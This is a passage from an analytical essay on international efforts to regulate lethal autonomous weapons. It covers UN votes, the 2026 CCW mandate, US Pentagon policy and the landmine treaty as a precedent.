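Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2022, 70 states made a joint statement in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, reports that in October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and Guterres asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026.

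Weeks later the First Committee approved its first resolution on the subject. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and the eight abstainers included China and Israel, according to the United Nations. The committee has approved a resolution every year since, and the full Assembly confirmed those of 2023 to 2025:

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for |
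|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163 for | – |

The full Assembly's figures come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* and, for 2025, from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which records six votes against and seven abstentions. Small changes in the totals mean little. In 2024, for example, the Assembly's count was higher than the committee's partly because Botswana, Grenada and three other states recorded votes in favour.

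The requests in the resolutions changed more than the vote counts. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were the first open to all states, and 96 attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution only asked the Geneva experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* called this request extremely disappointing, because most states wanted to start negotiating at once. The 2026 resolution, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument, and it still gained votes.

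Fewer states support the more demanding requests. The 2026 resolution received 163 votes in favour, while about 100 states backed binding rules within a short time at the November conference, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. OPB counts at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable, and seven formally proposed negotiations. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's list of countries in favour of a ban, published with the 2018 pledge and later extended, has only 30 names. The comparison is rough because a ban is stricter than binding rules, but governments have clearly moved towards the signers' position.

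### What the Review Conference agreed

The experts finished their text in early September 2026, and all 128 members accepted it. States that oppose a treaty could accept the text because it sets out elements of a possible instrument without settling whether that instrument would be binding. The Express Tribune reported that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

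Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators argued overnight about a few words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate".

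The talks ended early on Saturday with a two-year mandate. The experts will work out an instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol, A News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Max Tegmark, who had announced the 2018 pledge, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking for a 14th year.

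A protocol agreed in 2028 would still need ratification. The convention's protocol against blinding laser weapons was adopted in 1995 and took almost three years to come into force. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind its first members in about 2031. If the weapons would otherwise have become common in 2027, the 2018 pledge would have had to delay them by more than four years for the protocol to take effect first.

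The laser protocol shows that binding law is possible under the consensus rule. The members banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. But armies had little use for those lasers, whereas drones that resist jamming are valuable in a war already under way. Long talks in Geneva also favour the states that want no treaty, since they can build the weapons in the meantime and then argue that a ban comes too late.

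Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare a process outside the current framework, where a majority could write a treaty without waiting for states that object. This would probably produce a stronger treaty, but with fewer major military powers supporting it. In 2017, 122 states used such a process to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

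### Who shaped the talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has had the clearest influence on what a treaty might contain. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, while restricting the rest. This "two-tier" structure now appears in the secretary-general's calls for a treaty, which the 2025 resolution noted. On 28 August 2026, three days before the experts' last session, the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding instrument should include (ICRC, 2026).

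Campaigners kept the subject on governments' agendas, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the diplomats they worked with. The scientists' contribution is even harder to trace. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to invite the scientific community's views, which gave researchers a formal way to advise. But a government that cites scientists' warnings may not be responding to their pledge not to work on autonomous weapons, and it is hard to find one that says the pledge changed its position.

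### The case against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty say that the law of war already covers every weapon, including autonomous ones. Russia considers that law sufficient. India says a binding treaty is premature and has objected to a second set of talks in New York alongside those in Geneva. The United States has argued since 2018 that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate, so a ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

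In 2025 the US delegation also raised a broader objection, to a resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

The argument that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than soldiers has some force, because tired or frightened soldiers kill civilians too. But Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR that machines cannot read a situation as people can. They may fail to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the Geneva Conventions protect. This problem doesn't arise with guns that shoot down missiles, which the Red Cross would restrict but not ban. It would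 ban autonomous weapons that target people. The accuracy argument therefore counts against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but much less against the ban the Red Cross wants.

Cheating is a harder problem because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it, so a state that keeps the rule cannot tell whether its enemy does. Ukraine has more reason than most states to worry about Russian cheating, but it supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It may have expected that no protocol would restrict its own drones.

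### The Pentagon's own rule

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it need not involve manual control.

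Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new lethal autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and some defensive systems are exempt. The Pentagon can change these rules itself. Congress has so far required only notice of any change within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

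The most visible change in 2026 was in contracts, where "any lawful use" terms left the directive as one of the few remaining limits.

In March 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would forbid the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. Republicans controlled the Senate, and the following month Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI. Even if the bill passed, an officer might satisfy the authorization requirement by approving a list of targets without time to examine it, much as Cigna's doctors signed denials of insurance claims without reading the files.

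In late 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet in 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution that asked nuclear-armed states to ensure this human control. A vote against an international rule therefore does not prove that a government rejects the practice, though its own policy is easier to drop than an international rule.

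### The landmine treaty under threat

The landmine treaty is a good test of whether states stick to a binding law, because it also began with campaigners and bypassed the same convention. Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to write one elsewhere. In December 1997, 122 states signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them.

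Private promises did little to restrain the supply of landmines before governments agreed to the treaty banning them. Human Rights Watch asked 47 US companies that had supplied mine parts to stop doing so, and 17 agreed, including Motorola. But it published their answers in April 1997, only months before governments adopted the treaty. Temporary export bans, which the United States began in 1992, are a better example of a promise that came before a law.

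The case also shows that the condition on *U*, *L* and *d* is too strict. Armies had used mines for decades before the treaty, and many gave them up anyway. A law on autonomous weapons could likewise do some good after the weapons become common, so the extra time a pledge provides is less important.

In 2025 five members gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the threat from Russia and its ally Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Minefields also let a small army slow a larger one along a border that the small army cannot guard everywhere, and Finland's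 border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

About 160 members remain. Together they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and few of their governments have faced credible accusations of new use. Ukraine's has, and in 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines on their border, which Cambodia denied. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013, but passed 6,000 again in 2024, largely because of wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

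This is a good record, but most of the remaining members have no enemy massing troops at the border, so they give up little by staying in the treaty. Norway is more informative because it also borders Russia and decided to stay, which shows that a threatening neighbour does not by itself make a government leave. Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's, though, and other differences could explain the choice. The treaty appears to have preserved the norm where pressure stayed low and delayed its loss in five of the countries where pressure rose sharply, by more than 20 years in the three Baltic states.

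The treaty may also have influenced states outside it. OPB notes that the United States never ratified it but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. That restraint has depended on who is president. The Trump administration loosened the US limits in 2020, and the Biden administration restored them for most of the world in 2022. Biden then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

One reason the landmine ban lasted is that breaking it takes preparation. Finland had destroyed about a million mines, so after leaving the treaty it had to buy or make new ones before it could lay any. An army that kept a person in charge of its drones under a treaty could remove the approval step with a software update, perhaps overnight and without telling anyone. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore depend much more than the landmine ban does on records of who approved each attack, which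 the army could not alter and other members could inspect after a complaint. Armies that keep even their suppliers from seeing how they use AI are unlikely to accept such records and inspections easily.
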